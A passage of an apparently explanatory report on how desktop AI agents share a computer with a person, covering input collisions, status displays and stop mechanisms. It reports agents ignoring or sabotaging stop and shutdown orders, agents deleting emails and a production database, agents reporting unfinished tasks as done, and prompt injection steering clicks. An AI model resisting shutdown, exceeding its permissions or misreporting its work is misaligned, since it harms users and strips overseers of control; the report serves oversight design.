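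A harness can also pause the agent whenever it detects any human input. Codex's locked use goes further and relocks the Mac. That makes sense when the owner is supposed to be away, because any key press may come from somebody else. Pausing also suits an agent that has taken over the whole desktop for a turn, since alarmed people tend to grab the mouse. But it makes little sense for background work, because Maria touches the keyboard or mouse every few seconds for most of the day and the agent would stop whenever she was working.

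Waiting for a lull in typing is a compromise, and its effect depends on how long the lull must be. Suppose Maria pauses for 4 seconds between sentences. A harness that waits for 1 second of silence has 3 seconds to act, while one that waits for 5 seconds can't act until she finishes the email. A short wait is fine for entering "1450" but risky for typing a paragraph, because Maria may resume halfway through it. The harness could check again between short pieces of text, though it would then have to find where it left off when she stops.

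If the agent asks before it takes the foreground, Maria can finish her sentence first. Asking also interrupts her, so this works best when the agent rarely needs the foreground. Her answer applies only to what she was doing when she gave it.

The remaining option is to divide the windows between Maria and the agent, so that they don't need to take turns. OpenAI, for example, advises giving Codex its own browser. Maria is partly responsible for enforcing this division, because OpenAI also tells people to cancel the task if Codex starts working in the wrong window.

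These rules work better together than alone. A reasonable harness would divide the windows between the person and the agent by default. It would ask before the agent needs the foreground, wait for a lull in the person's activity before taking it, and pause the agent on any human input during that time. It should block the person's input only while running short, tested scripts.

### Claude's rule and OpenGCUA's

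On macOS 15 or later, Claude's background mode combines several of these methods. It divides the windows between the person and the agent, asks before it first uses the full screen in each session and, according to Anthropic, "generally waits" while the person is typing.

Android Authority reports that Claude will wait for the person to finish typing before it tries to take over the keyboard. Anthropic says only that Claude "generally" waits, which is the safer guide because it allows for exceptions. Anthropic's help article doesn't define how long a pause ends the typing, and it mentions only typing. The stated rule doesn't require Claude to wait if Maria is dragging a picture across a slide or has just selected a paragraph to delete.

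After the first permission in a session, Maria's only protection against a takeover is that Claude waits while she is using the computer. Claude might take over while she's reading a contract if she hasn't touched a key for a minute. A brief notice with a "not now" button before each later takeover would inconvenience her very little.

Anthropic describes the waiting as part of background work, so it may not happen when people choose "Full control" or use the terminal version of Claude Code.

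Alibaba's OpenGCUA coordinates with the user before foreground input. Its rule depends mostly on what the agent needs to do, whereas Claude's also depends on whether the person is typing. Zhou and colleagues give the model a function for asking the user questions. The harness keeps the program's variables and the task record while it waits for the answer, so the agent can resume where it stopped.

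An action in OpenGCUA also keeps its target window when Maria switches to something else. Zhou and colleagues add that the agent must not assume it caused every change it sees. Suppose the agent clicks "Save" and the click fails, but Maria saves the file a second later. The next screenshot shows a saved file, so an agent that makes this assumption will conclude that its click worked. A log of what the harness sent isn't enough to show whether the agent saved the file, because a click can reach an app and still have no effect.

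### Telling human input from the agent's

Any rule that makes the agent wait or pause depends on knowing which input came from the person. Operating systems provide some of this information. Windows marks keyboard and mouse events that software has injected, and a program that monitors input can read the mark. On a Mac, an event can carry the ID of the process that created it. On both systems, a harness can also attach its own label to the events it sends.

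A simple idle timer, which counts the seconds since the last input, is less useful because the agent's own injected events can reset it. The harness may then wait because of the agent's input rather than the person's.

The mark for injected input has a more serious weakness, because not all injected input comes from an agent. People who dictate, use an on-screen keyboard or control their computer from another device may produce injected events too, much like the touchpad gestures that UiPath can't block. A harness that ignored all injected input would keep working while a person who relies on dictation was mid-sentence.

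It's safer for the harness to recognise its own events and treat everything else as the person's. It will then sometimes pause for another agent or for a program that jiggles the mouse to keep the computer awake, but a needless pause does less harm than a collision. Real mouse movement can also cause a needless pause, such as when someone knocks the desk.

This doesn't work well inside a virtual machine if the person's input and the agent's both arrive through the same remote connection. The software that forwards the input would have to label it as the person's or the agent's before it reaches the virtual machine.

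The harness also detects Maria's typing late, when her first key press arrives. If the agent has the focus at that moment, the letter may already be in the wrong window. The harness can stop the next action, but it can't prevent the first collision. When Maria is reading, watching a video call or giving a presentation, there is no input to detect, although a takeover would annoy her just as much.

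### A test that scores both sides

Most tests of computer-use agents don't measure how well an agent shares the computer with a person. Zhou and colleagues point out that benchmarks typically start from a prepared desktop and reserve the machine for the agent. OSWorld, a widely used benchmark that runs its tasks in a virtual machine, works this way. A harness that took the focus on every click could get a perfect score, because no one else is using the machine during the test.

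The study by Chang and colleagues comes closer, because it scored both the person's task and the agent's. Each correct sum earned one point, and each correct spreadsheet entry earned three. A wrong entry lost participants 12 points, and the researchers had the agent make two mistakes in every column to give people a reason to watch it. Participants averaged 115 points doing both tasks alone and between 139 and 162 with the agent, depending on how the system displayed its progress. The smallest of those gains could be due to chance.

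But the agent worked in a virtual machine on the same laptop, and participants couldn't rearrange the windows. This design let the study measure the burden of divided attention, but not collisions between person and agent over the pointer or input focus.

Researchers could keep the double score and put both parties on one desktop. The test would have three parts:

1. A person works without the agent. She types a text from paper, drags files into folders and copies figures from one document to another.
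2. The agent does its own task on the same machine while nobody touches it.
3. Both work at once, with a separate session for each rule about who gives way. The order of the sessions varies from person to person.

The disturbance to the person is the difference between her results in the shared sessions and her results alone, including letters typed into the wrong window, files put in the wrong folder, wrong pastes and time spent waiting. The disturbance to the agent is the corresponding difference in tasks completed, misplaced clicks, cancelled clicks and total time. Both measures are necessary because a harness that pauses whenever the person presses a key would leave her almost undisturbed but might never finish its task.

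Thirty people who each type for eight minutes at 200 keystrokes a minute produce 48,000 keystrokes. If none went astray, the researchers could be fairly confident that the true rate was below 1 in 16,000, at least for those apps, assuming stray keystrokes occur independently. One person trying out a product for an afternoon can't establish a limit anywhere near that low.

Recording somebody's typing and mouse movements would make the test easier to repeat, because each harness would receive the same input. But if a program replays the recording, its events are marked as injected input, and a harness that checks for physical key presses won't detect a person. To avoid this, the researchers would need a small USB device that identifies itself as a keyboard and mouse and replays the recording.

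## Whether the person can see what the agent is doing

Maria can step in only if she notices that something is wrong. She may need to know that an agent has access to her computer, what it is acting on now, what it plans to do next, and what it has already done. Products use a different kind of signal for each, and a good signal for one can mislead her about another.

### Signals for access, activity, intent and history

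The usual sign that an agent has access to the computer is a system notification, such as the one macOS shows when Claude Code starts using the screen. Notifications normally disappear after a few seconds, so someone could come back from lunch to a machine that an agent still controls and see nothing unusual. Recent versions of macOS also show a small symbol in the menu bar while an app records the screen. An agent that works entirely through the accessibility tree can press buttons without recording the screen, so the symbol doesn't appear. A similar symbol appears during an ordinary video call with screen sharing, so seeing one doesn't necessarily mean an agent is in control.

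Some products draw an extra cursor to show what an agent is touching now. With three of Cua Driver's coloured cursors on the screen, Maria can see which agent is working in her spreadsheet, as long as the spreadsheet is visible. The cursor also shows only the agent's work on the screen. Bonacci and colleagues warn that an agent may be making no progress even though its cursor is moving, and that an agent that seems idle may be changing a file with another tool.

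The agent's intentions are harder to show. Zhou and colleagues have the model write a short statement of purpose before each program it runs, and the harness can display this statement to the person. In one task, the model summed up a 64-line program as changing the status of 29 sales leads and leaving the customers' details alone. Maria could read that in a few seconds, but she would be unlikely to read the program.

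Benchmark scores fell slightly when the models had to write these statements, from 62.4 to 61.5 for one model and from 56.7 to 53.3 for another. The scores come from selected runs, so the drop may be noise. Zhou and colleagues say the statements are mainly meant to help people understand the agent, but they report no test of whether the statements do this.

Even a clear statement of intent gives Maria no time to object if the program starts as soon as the model has written it. The same model writes the statement and the program, so a prompt injection could affect both. In Xu's tests, Claude reported clicking the right button when it had clicked a hostile window, and a statement of intent could be wrong in the same way.

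To see what an agent has done, the person needs a record that identifies the agent. Cua Driver's session identifiers let a developer who finds a wrong column trace it to one agent and look at that agent's recording. Separate Windows accounts for agents similarly help show which agent acted in the system's event logs.

A logged click may have had no effect, so the task list that Zhou and colleagues give their models has separate statuses for changes the model hasn't checked and changes it reports having checked. In a form-filling task, the model marked the form as unchecked after entering the fields, and changed the status only after it had clicked "Submit" and read the page's confirmation. Nothing independent confirms the model's report, but the status is still more useful to Maria than a tick that appears whenever the agent clicks something.

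### Hard to miss or easy to forget

Maria easily notices an agent that uses foreground control, but she can do little except watch it. Background control lets her keep working, though she may then forget about the agent.

Before building Sidekick, Chang and colleagues surveyed 15 users of generative AI tools and observed three people experienced with computer-use agents. Twelve participants moved on to other work while a tool handled a long or complex task. Some kept switching back to check on it because they got few signs of progress. People often didn't find out until long afterwards that a computer-use agent had finished or got stuck.

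A person can watch an agent without understanding what it's doing, though. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), Pu, Cai and colleagues interviewed 12 people at a large technology company, nearly all of whom used agents several times a day. Ten often watched the agent to catch mistakes. One of them noticed an agent looking in the wrong folder and stopped it, but most found the agent's running account of its work hard to follow. Another often missed the end of a run despite watching for it. These people used coding, research and media-generation agents, so the problem isn't limited to agents that control a desktop.

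*Calm Agent* (Jin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues for having agents work in the background. A task can run for hours while the person gives it only a few seconds at a time, so the paper argues that the interface should make those brief visits easy. It distinguishes three reasons for a visit: to give or revise a goal, to adjust something with an existing control, and to check the current state.

The desktop prototype Orvlet shows each task as a small label at the edge of the screen, with the task's status and main control. The label fades after three seconds without interaction, and pointing at it brings up a card with more detail. If the agent needs an answer, its question appears at the edge of the screen without taking the input focus, and stays there until the person reads or dismisses it. The person can also open a history of tasks.

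Jin and colleagues demonstrate this design with background music, clocks and a countdown, a count of stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, and a comparison of two share prices, but they report no user study. Fading seems fine for music, but if an agent has access to Maria's mail, fading could hide that access, which is what she most needs to remember. Jin and colleagues say that a signal's prominence should fit the need for attention, and they recognise that requests from several tasks could interrupt her in succession or hide one another.

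### Sidekick and the planted mistakes

Sidekick has had a proper test, the experiment in which Chang and colleagues had people do sums beside an agent that made planted mistakes in a spreadsheet. The 30 participants were 22.6 years old on average, and the researchers recruited them at their university. Each person did eight sessions of eight minutes. They worked alone in the first and last, and used each of three displays twice in between, in an order that varied from person to person:

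- a chat window with the agent's text messages
- the same chat, plus a small window with a one-sentence summary of the agent's current state
- Sidekick, which added a thumbnail, a warning colour and a spoken replay of recent actions to that small window and the chat

While a participant watched the agent directly, Sidekick also read out its reasoning and marked its clicks on the screen.

Sidekick set the warning colour by having a second AI model compare screenshots from before and after each action. More than three failures in a row turned the window yellow, more than six turned it orange, and more than eight turned it red and paused the agent.

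| | Wrong spreadsheet entries | Spreadsheet points | Total points | Perceived workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | not compared | not compared | 115 | 64 |
| Chat | 2.5 | 79 | 148 | 53 |
| Chat and text summary | 2.3 | 69 | 139 | 56 |
| Sidekick | 1.3 | 98 | 162 | 54 |

Sidekick roughly halved the wrong entries compared with chat, and this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Participants also rated it better for noticing errors in time to act. They didn't switch to the agent more often. Each look took about 9 seconds, compared with 13 for chat, but that difference could be due to chance. Workload was about the same with all three displays.

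The result for both jobs together is weaker. Sidekick clearly beat the text summary, but its 14-point lead over chat could be chance (p = 0.079). Subtracting the spreadsheet points from the totals leaves about 64 points for the sums with Sidekick and 69 with chat. That difference could also be chance, but it's consistent with the display taking a little attention away from the sums.

Sidekick's lead over chat also depends on the scoring. If the penalty for a wrong entry had been 3 points instead of 12 and everybody had behaved the same way, the lead would have been only about 3.5 points. A richer display is therefore more useful to Maria when the agent is entering payments than when it is renaming holiday photos.

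Chang and colleagues tested Sidekick's features all together, so it's unclear which ones helped. Twenty-one participants said the colours showed them the agent's state and helped them step in. But the colour changed only after at least four failures in a row, so a single wrong score would normally have left the window green. The colours were probably most useful when the agent got stuck, while the thumbnails and replays may have helped people find the planted mistakes.

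Participants reported two problems with the text summary that could also affect other status windows. One said its unchanging colour made it seem that everything was fine, and another found the text impossible to read while calculating. Showing more information can also be unwelcome. One participant found that Sidekick split their attention and would have preferred a simple colour cue on demand.

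### What people do during a short wait

Agents often keep a person waiting for a minute or two, which is too short to start on something else properly. Pu and colleagues built Sidecar, a side chat for these waits. It reads the main agent's work as it happens and lists decisions the agent made without being asked, along with ideas the person might want to explore. The person can ask Sidecar questions, but it can't change the work in progress.

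Sixteen employees of a large technology company each did two tasks of about 15 minutes, one with the side chat and one without. Eight made short promotional videos and eight built small web apps. The median wait was 72 seconds with the side chat and 76 seconds without it.

Participants left the agent's browser tab in 7 of 63 waits with the side chat, compared with 26 of 56 without it. With the side chat, they spent 13% of their waiting time in other tabs, down from 35%. On a seven-point scale, the median rating for attention drifting away fell from 6 to 3, and the rating for progress during the wait rose from 2 to 5. Mental demand also rose, from 2.5 to 5. Some participants felt that new suggestions kept arriving before they had dealt with the last one.

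The side chat had less effect on whether people understood the agent. The median rating for understanding what it was doing rose from 4.5 to 5, and the rating for noticing choices nobody had asked for rose from 5 to 6. Both changes could easily be due to chance. In interviews, six participants described catching an unwanted decision while the agent was still working, so the chat may have a real benefit that a study of 16 people was too small to confirm. Pu and colleagues didn't plant any mistakes, so they couldn't count how many mistakes people missed.

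Five participants said novelty was part of the appeal, and the agents worked through chat rather than on a shared desktop. Keeping people in the agent's tab also wouldn't necessarily help Maria, who may have delegated the job so she could write her email.

### Choices that nobody sees

Most of the signals described so far are designed for people who can see the screen. In *Morae*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) studied people who are blind or have low vision. Four of them, all new to such agents, used a browser agent for a week on their own tasks. They made 576 requests that the websites could carry out. The agent reported finishing 484 of these but did only 189 correctly.

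In 113 of the remaining 295 cases, the agent had failed. In the other 182, it had made a choice that the person should have made. For example, one participant asked for the cheapest sweetened sparkling water, and several flavours shared the lowest price. The agent picked one without mentioning the others, some of which had better ratings. Follow-up interviews suggest that in 95% of such cases, participants hadn't realised there was a choice.

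The agent kept a numbered list of its actions, but participants seldom learned from it whether a task had worked. They asked for sounds or short messages during the work and a clear confirmation at the end. They still valued the agent. In a comparison on selected tasks, they completed 40% with the agent, taking 42 seconds per task, and 25% with a screen reader alone, taking 217 seconds per task.

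Morae, the agent that Peng and colleagues then built, pauses when it finds a choice like this. At each step, the model checks whether several options fit the request or whether the request leaves something out. If so, Morae collects enough detail for the person to decide and presents the options in a form that a screen reader can read. It plays different sounds for clicking, typing, needing an answer and completing an action. The person can also ask a second model to check the result.

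Peng and colleagues tested the pauses on 256 tasks, half of which needed a pause. Morae paused at the right step in 65.6% of the tasks that needed it, compared with 50.8% for Operator, an early OpenAI browser agent. But Morae finished only 44.8% of the tasks that needed no pause, while Operator finished 55.5%. Going by the published rates, Morae interrupted the person needlessly in about 38% of those tasks. If a third of requests contain a real choice, roughly as in the field study, more than half of Morae's pauses would be unnecessary or too early. Morae used GPT-4o, and newer models may be better at judging when to pause.

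Ten other blind or low-vision people then compared Morae with Operator and a basic browser agent on nine tasks in three applications. With Morae, they completed more tasks, chose options that better matched their preferences and felt more in control. The group was small, but the results are consistent with the field study.

A blind person can't see a coloured cursor or a window that turns yellow, so those signals need equivalents in sound or in text that a screen reader can read. Long spoken updates could overlap with the screen reader's speech, so Morae's short sounds are a better model than Sidekick's running commentary. Sound can also help sighted people. One Sidekick participant could still hear what the agent was doing after going back to the sums.

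Background work can also hide choices from the person. If Maria's agent shops in a window covered by her email, she won't see the other bottles either. She can bring the window forward, but she'll only do that if she suspects there is something to see. It would help her more if the agent paused to show her the choice than if it moved a cursor around where she can't see it.

### Whether more display helps

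Showing people more of what the agent is doing doesn't reliably help them catch mistakes. Participants left fewer errors with Sidekick and reported no extra workload. The text summary made no clear difference to errors, and the side chat made people think harder but didn't measurably help them notice the agent's choices. A signal probably helps most when it changes because something is wrong or the agent needs an answer.

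For Maria, a sensible default would be a small indicator that stays on while an agent has access and changes when the agent is acting, stuck or waiting for her. She could open it to see the statement of intent and the record of actions. The indicator shouldn't turn green merely because the software hasn't detected a problem, since it may have missed one.

An experiment could test this by varying the warnings and the amount of display independently. Participants would do ordinary office work for several weeks, long enough for the novelty to wear off, while an agent worked in background windows. One group would get a plain dot and another a full display with thumbnails, intent statements and replays. Half of each group would also get warnings from the same automatic detector, including its false alarms. Blind participants would use versions with sound and screen-reader text.

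The agent would occasionally get stuck, enter a believable but wrong figure, or open a file outside its task. These mistakes would have to be rare. In the Sidekick study, one entry in eight was deliberately wrong, so participants had good reason to keep checking. If an agent makes only one mistake in 500 entries, people may stop looking at even an excellent display.

The researchers would count how many mistakes people caught before the mistakes did harm, how many false alarms people acted on, and how much of their own work they lost. If people with the full display caught more mistakes even without warnings, the extra detail would be worth some distraction. If people with the dot and warnings caught just as many, developers could leave the rest of the display closed until someone asks for it.

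## Whether the person can always stop the agent

Noticing a mistake helps Maria only if she can stop the agent before it does more damage. Suppose she sees it typing a customer's bank details into the wrong form and presses the stop key. The interruption path is everything that happens from that key press until the agent's input stops reaching the computer, which can be well after the word "stopped" appears on the screen.

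### From the key press to the last click

In a typical desktop agent, the path has six links, and any of them can break:

1. Maria presses the key. She has to be at the keyboard and know which key it is. If a program has blocked her input with BlockInput, the press may never get through.
2. A system-wide listener picks up the press, whichever app is in front. It can't do this if the harness has crashed. macOS can also hide keystrokes from other programs while a password field has the focus, so a listener that reads ordinary keystrokes may miss the stop.
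3. The harness registers the stop. If it's waiting for a command to finish, it may not check until then.
4. The harness interrupts the action under way, such as a half-typed paragraph. It can't recall events that it has already handed to the operating system.
5. The harness discards the queued actions, including the rest of a batch and any planned retries.
6. The harness cancels its request to the model or ignores the answer. Otherwise, a reply that the model was already writing can arrive seconds later with new clicks.

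Developers can easily overlook the last two links. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, lists design decisions for harnesses, drawn mainly from building one called Crewroom, and describes several ways a stop can fail. If an approval prompt stays on the screen after Maria stops the agent, a late click on "Allow" can still run the step. If the stop arrives while the harness is waiting to retry a failed request, the harness may treat the stop as another failure. Checking for a stop once per round adds little overhead, but Joshi notes that an action can still run before the next check. Checking before every action and every new request to the model prevents this.

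A harness can cut off the model in the middle of a reply. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) describes NightWatch, which monitors the screen while the model is working. In a server-monitoring task, NightWatch cancelled the model's reply partway through because a second alarm had appeared. In a colour-matching game, the swatches moved during the 5.8 seconds the model took to produce a click, so NightWatch discarded the click. Changes on the screen triggered both interventions, but a stop key could presumably trigger the same code.

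### Claude's Esc key

When Claude Code has control of the screen, pressing Esc in any app immediately aborts the current action, so the user doesn't have to find the terminal first. Claude Code also consumes the key press, so the app in front never receives it. Anthropic gives prompt injection as the reason. Esc closes dialogs in most apps, so hostile text on a web page could otherwise get Claude to press Esc and dismiss a security warning before the user has read it. Consuming the key press also lets the user stop the action without closing a dialog in the app.

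Esc suits a takeover because alarmed people tend to press it anyway, and Tom isn't supposed to be typing then. It would be a worse choice for background work, because Maria uses it to close menus and cancel edits in spreadsheet cells, and programmers who use the text editor Vim press it constantly. If each press stopped the agent, the agent might never finish, and if the harness kept each press from reaching her applications, she would lose a key she needs. A rarer key combination avoids both problems, but she's less likely to remember it in a hurry, so the harness should show it on screen while the agent has access.

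The listener should also accept a stop from an on-screen keyboard or voice control, even if it arrives as injected input. Another program could then stop the agent by sending the same key, but a needless stop usually does much less harm than a missed one.

### Ctrl+C, a button, the session and the process

Tom can also press Ctrl+C, but this only works when the terminal has focus. If Claude has just brought another app to the front, Tom has to click on the terminal first, and Claude may take the focus away again before he presses the keys.

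Joshi found a worse problem with Ctrl+C in Crewroom. The harness was carrying out a single request from the command line, and the stop came during a 30-second command. In all three trials, Crewroom immediately reported "aborted before completion", but the command ran to the end and made its change. A person who believed the message would have had no reason to check for the change.

To prevent this, a harness can end the whole process group, which normally includes the command and any programs it has started. Any harness that runs commands could have the same fault, though three trials of one developer's harness don't show how common the failure is.

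A stop button is easier to find than a key combination, as long as the window is visible. During a takeover, though, Maria needs the pointer to click the button, and the agent may be moving the same pointer. The button also does nothing if the app that displays it has frozen.

Closing the session may not stop the agent. Closing a window may remove only the display while a background process keeps running. If the agent works on a Cloud PC, closing the remote connection normally leaves that machine on.

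Ending the process through Force Quit on a Mac or Task Manager on Windows works even when the harness has hung. In Joshi's tests, killing Crewroom's main process also ended the running command in all three trials, although an ordinary stop had not. But Joshi has seen commands keep running after a crash in other harnesses. Ending the process also gives the harness no chance to clean up, so Maria should try the stop key first and end the process only if anything keeps moving.

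### Stopping without the model's help

The weakest control is a chat message telling the agent to stop, because the model has to process the message and follow it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case involving OpenClaw, an agent program that can work in a person's accounts. A director of alignment at Meta watched her agent start deleting the emails in her Gmail inbox. Her repeated stop commands had no effect, and she couldn't stop the agent from her phone, so she had to get to her computer and end the process there. By then the agent had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

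In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) tested how often agents checking a server's disk space, memory and load would obey an order to halt. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, didn't stop in any of 40 trials. They never mentioned the order when it was part of a command's output. When it arrived as a message in the conversation, they acknowledged it every time but still ran an average of about 2.5 more commands. In a later run of the command-output version, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials.

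Another experiment compared two ways of stopping six models during a simulated task. When the model simply received an order to stop, only 28 of 120 runs (23%) stopped. When the harness ended the run as soon as it detected the order, all 120 stopped. Munirathinam points out that the design guarantees this result, because the model never gets another turn.

These agents ran commands instead of using a screen. Several of the models are old, and the order was presented as coming from an operator and often arrived through the server, so current models may well obey their own user more often. But if the harness can end the run, stopping the agent doesn't have to depend on the model obeying.

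Munirathinam cites an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues (2025) in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of trials so they could finish their task, even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends placing stop mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, where the agent can't tamper with them. On Maria's computer, the agent's commands shouldn't have permission to end the listener, because the agent could do so by accident while closing programs to free up memory.

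A person should be able to stop the agent without finding its window. Another app may cover the window, the harness may have hidden it, or it may be on a different virtual desktop. A blind person may also need many keystrokes to reach a stop button that a sighted person can click at once. A system-wide stop key avoids this search, and if the key fails, the person can still end the process through the operating system.

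### How much the agent types after a stop

Even a stop method that works takes time to halt the agent, mostly because harnesses check for a stop only at certain points. In *Anchor*, Rana and Ivanov (2026) describe a harness they built to test agents on business software. By default, it takes 12 milliseconds to type a character and 80 milliseconds per action, and the model can request up to 16 actions in one call.

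Suppose an agent with these settings is typing a paragraph of 400 characters:

400 × 0.012 s = 4.8 s

If Maria presses the stop key after one second, the agent has typed about 83 characters. A harness that checks for the stop key only between actions lets the agent type the other 317, which takes another 3.8 seconds. That may be long enough to finish a message, and some chat apps will send it if the text ends with a line break.

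A harness that checks only between calls can take much longer to stop. If one call contains eight clicks and eight paragraphs of that length, the typing takes 38.4 seconds and the 16 action delays add 1.3 seconds. If Maria pressed the key at the start, the agent would keep working for almost 40 seconds.

Typing in short pieces removes most of this delay. If the harness checks after every ten characters, the longest wait for a check is 0.12 seconds. The Anchor harness runs on a virtual display with nobody sitting at it, so its developers had little reason to care about the delay. Products may use other settings, but the delay is still the sum of the time the harness takes to notice the key, the wait until its next check, and any time needed to interrupt the action.

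On a shared desktop, it is probably better for the agent to type in short pieces than to send a whole paragraph to the operating system at once. Typing in pieces is somewhat slower, but once the whole paragraph has been sent, the person can stop almost none of it.

### Programs that contain loops

The delay can be much longer when the model writes programs instead of lists of actions, as OpenAI recommends for GPT-6 Astra, because a program can contain loops.

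Suppose the agent writes a program that adds a 50-character note to each of 200 customer records. With Anchor's timing, clicking and typing one note takes 0.76 seconds, so the program runs for about two and a half minutes. Maria notices after ten records that the note is wrong. If the harness checks for a stop only when the program ends, her stop takes effect only after the other 190 customers get the wrong note too. If the program contains a loop that never ends, the harness never reaches the check.

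A limit on the number of model responses doesn't solve this. OpenAI's sample code for developers allows at most 20 responses, but each response can contain a program with thousands of clicks. The main loop in the Python sample doesn't check whether the person has asked it to stop. OpenAI tells developers to support cancellation and to set limits on steps, time or cost, so the sample is only a starting point. It also advises running the program in an isolated browser or virtual machine, where a runaway loop can't take over Maria's pointer.

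OpenAI's Python sample uses PyAutoGUI, an automation library with a fail-safe. If the person pushes the pointer into a corner of the screen, the library raises an error, which normally ends the program. This is a good emergency stop because it needs no window or keyboard shortcut. But the sample relies on the model to keep the fail-safe on. The tool description includes an instruction to do so, but the model's code could turn it off with one line.

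The program could also defeat the fail-safe by accident. Programmers often write loops that catch any error and move on to the next record, so that one bad record doesn't stop the whole job. A loop like that would treat Maria's emergency stop as a bad record and move on to the next one.

A more dependable harness runs the model's program in a separate process and ends that process from outside when the person presses stop. It can also pass the program's clicks and key presses through a gate that the program can't change. Closing the gate stops this input at once, even if the program takes another second to end. The harness still has to end the process because the gate doesn't stop the program from changing files or sending data over the network.

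Developers should test the stop many times, because it may fail only at certain moments. Joshi recommends pressing stop in every phase of a run, including while the model is replying, while an approval prompt is open and during a retry wait, and repeating the test 30 times in the phases most sensitive to timing. One of Joshi's own stop tests failed once in ten runs, and the cause is still unknown. Even after 30 successes in a row, the true failure rate could still be nearly 10%. For a desktop agent, the test should also count the characters and clicks that arrive after the stop.

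### Stopping at once or finishing the step

Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, point out that how well a stop works depends partly on what happens to an action already in progress. The system could abort it or finish the current step, and the paper leaves the choice open.

Feng and colleagues examined 22 publicly available agent systems and identified six interface patterns that regulators could require. One lets the person interrupt the agent or take over from it. The others are a visible record of the agent's plans and actions, a mode that requires supervision on sensitive sites, rules that the person can set, an agent memory that the person can edit, and a sandbox that shows whether it's still intact. They argue that without regulation, developers might remove such features for convenience or under market pressure.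 The study didn't measure how quickly the agents stopped. A law that required only a stop button could allow a slow one, though Feng and colleagues want evaluators to check that each pattern works as expected.

Stopping immediately is nearly always right when the agent is typing or clicking, because half a sentence in a form does little harm if nobody submits it. Other steps do more harm if they are left half done. Suppose the agent is correcting Maria's accounts by taking €500 out of one category and then adding it to another. If it stops in between, the accounts are wrong by €500. Finishing would take a second, but Maria may have pressed stop because the correction itself was a mistake, and the harness can't determine why she pressed it.

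This choice is harder in some industries. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) contrasts an escalator, which anyone may stop with a red button, with a process plant, which operators have to shut down in sequence. Even an escalator can injure riders if it stops suddenly. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings a system to a halt in a safe state, but only for systems the Act classifies as high-risk. The requirement applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

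Most desktop work is fairly safe to interrupt, so aborting should be the default. A developer can list a few exceptions in advance, such as moving a file between drives, and give each a limit of a second or two. The harness should tell the person what it's finishing, and pressing stop again should abort that as well. The model shouldn't be able to add exceptions during a task, because a prompt injection could make it treat every step as too dangerous to interrupt.

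Developers can also avoid the problem by making a step take effect all at once. A program can write its changes to a temporary copy of a file and replace the original with that copy at the end. If Maria stops the agent before the replacement, the original is unchanged.

### Incidents in which people couldn't stop an agent

Wang and colleagues provide the broadest record of failures between people and AI agents. They combined two public collections of AI incidents, totaling 3,754 records, and searched them for agents by product name, tag and title. Removing duplicates and cases that didn't fit left 695 incidents. Two researchers developed 12 types of failure over more than 16 rounds. To check that the types were clear, both coded the same 139 incidents independently, and they agreed well.

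Three of the types concern stopping, and an incident can belong to several:

| Type of failure | Incidents | Share of the 695 | Agent acting with high autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person couldn't easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 81 | 12% | 36 |
| The problem was visible, but there was no real chance to stop it in time | 60 | 9% | 54 |
| An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a human failed | 42 | 6% | 17 |

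Most of these incidents don't involve desktop agents. In 453 of the 695, the person was involved each time the system contributed, as in a conversation with a chatbot. One man's Alexa speaker started playing loud music at 2 am while he was out, and he couldn't stop it from his phone. The police eventually entered his flat and unplugged the speaker.

The counts also can't show how often agents fail to stop, because the collections contain only publicly reported cases, and people rarely report that a stop key worked. Wang and colleagues also checked a sample of 280 records that the search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study. The taxonomy is more useful as a list of what to test, because it separates cases where the person has no way to stop the agent, has no time to stop it, or uses a stop control that fails.

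Perez studied a similar question using about 1,400 incidents of AI harm, which two language models coded independently. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible in principle, the usual obstacle was a lack of technical means in incidents with agents, and a lack of anyone with the legal authority in cases of informational or economic harm. This suggests that better stop controls would help with agents in particular, though the models' coding of what could have happened may be wrong because it was based only on reports.

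Better ways to stop the agent wouldn't help in every case. Wang and colleagues describe a coding agent that deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. To stop it, someone watching would have had to understand the command and press the key within that time. Requiring approval before the deletion, or keeping a backup the agent couldn't reach, would have given the company a much better chance of keeping its data.

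## How control is released and work resumed

When the agent stops, the user needs the desktop back in working order. If the user wants the agent to continue later, it also needs information about what changed while the user was in control.

### When to release control

A harness can release the desktop at several points:

| Release point | What the person gains | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| After each action | She can work while the model thinks | Focus keeps switching, and open menus may close |
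| When the agent is idle | She gets the desktop back without asking | A thinking model can look idle |
| At the end of a turn | She gets one clear handover | She waits while the model thinks |
| At the end of the task | The agent's windows stay as it left them | The agent may hold the desktop while it waits for an answer |

Suppose an agent's turn has 30 actions of half a second each, with 5 seconds of thinking before each one. The turn takes 165 seconds, but the agent uses the pointer for only 15. If it releases control after each action, the user gets the other 150 seconds in five-second intervals. Cua Driver's foreground method works this way, putting the previous app back in front after each input. This suits a single click but not a menu, because many menus close when their app loses focus.

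It's hard to choose the right length for an idle timer. Xu measured gaps of up to 13 seconds between the agent looking at the screen and clicking, so a ten-second timer would sometimes release the desktop in the middle of a step. It's more reliable to release the desktop when the harness is waiting for something that doesn't need the screen, such as Maria's answer or a long shell command.

Claude Code brings hidden apps back at the end of each turn. According to Vaughan, Codex on Windows kept control of the desktop for the whole task in June 2026. Releasing foreground control at the end of each turn seems the best default, with an earlier release whenever the agent asks a question.

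An agent with its own desktop never takes control of the user's, but someone still has to shut down the agent's desktop. OpenAI tells developers who rent hosted desktops to set a session timeout, release the session even if the run fails, and check the provider's dashboard if cleanup fails. In Cua's hosted service, a program releases its claim on a sandbox when it finishes, but sandboxes in the pool can keep running and incurring charges until a person or an expiry rule deletes the pool.

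### What a clean return restores

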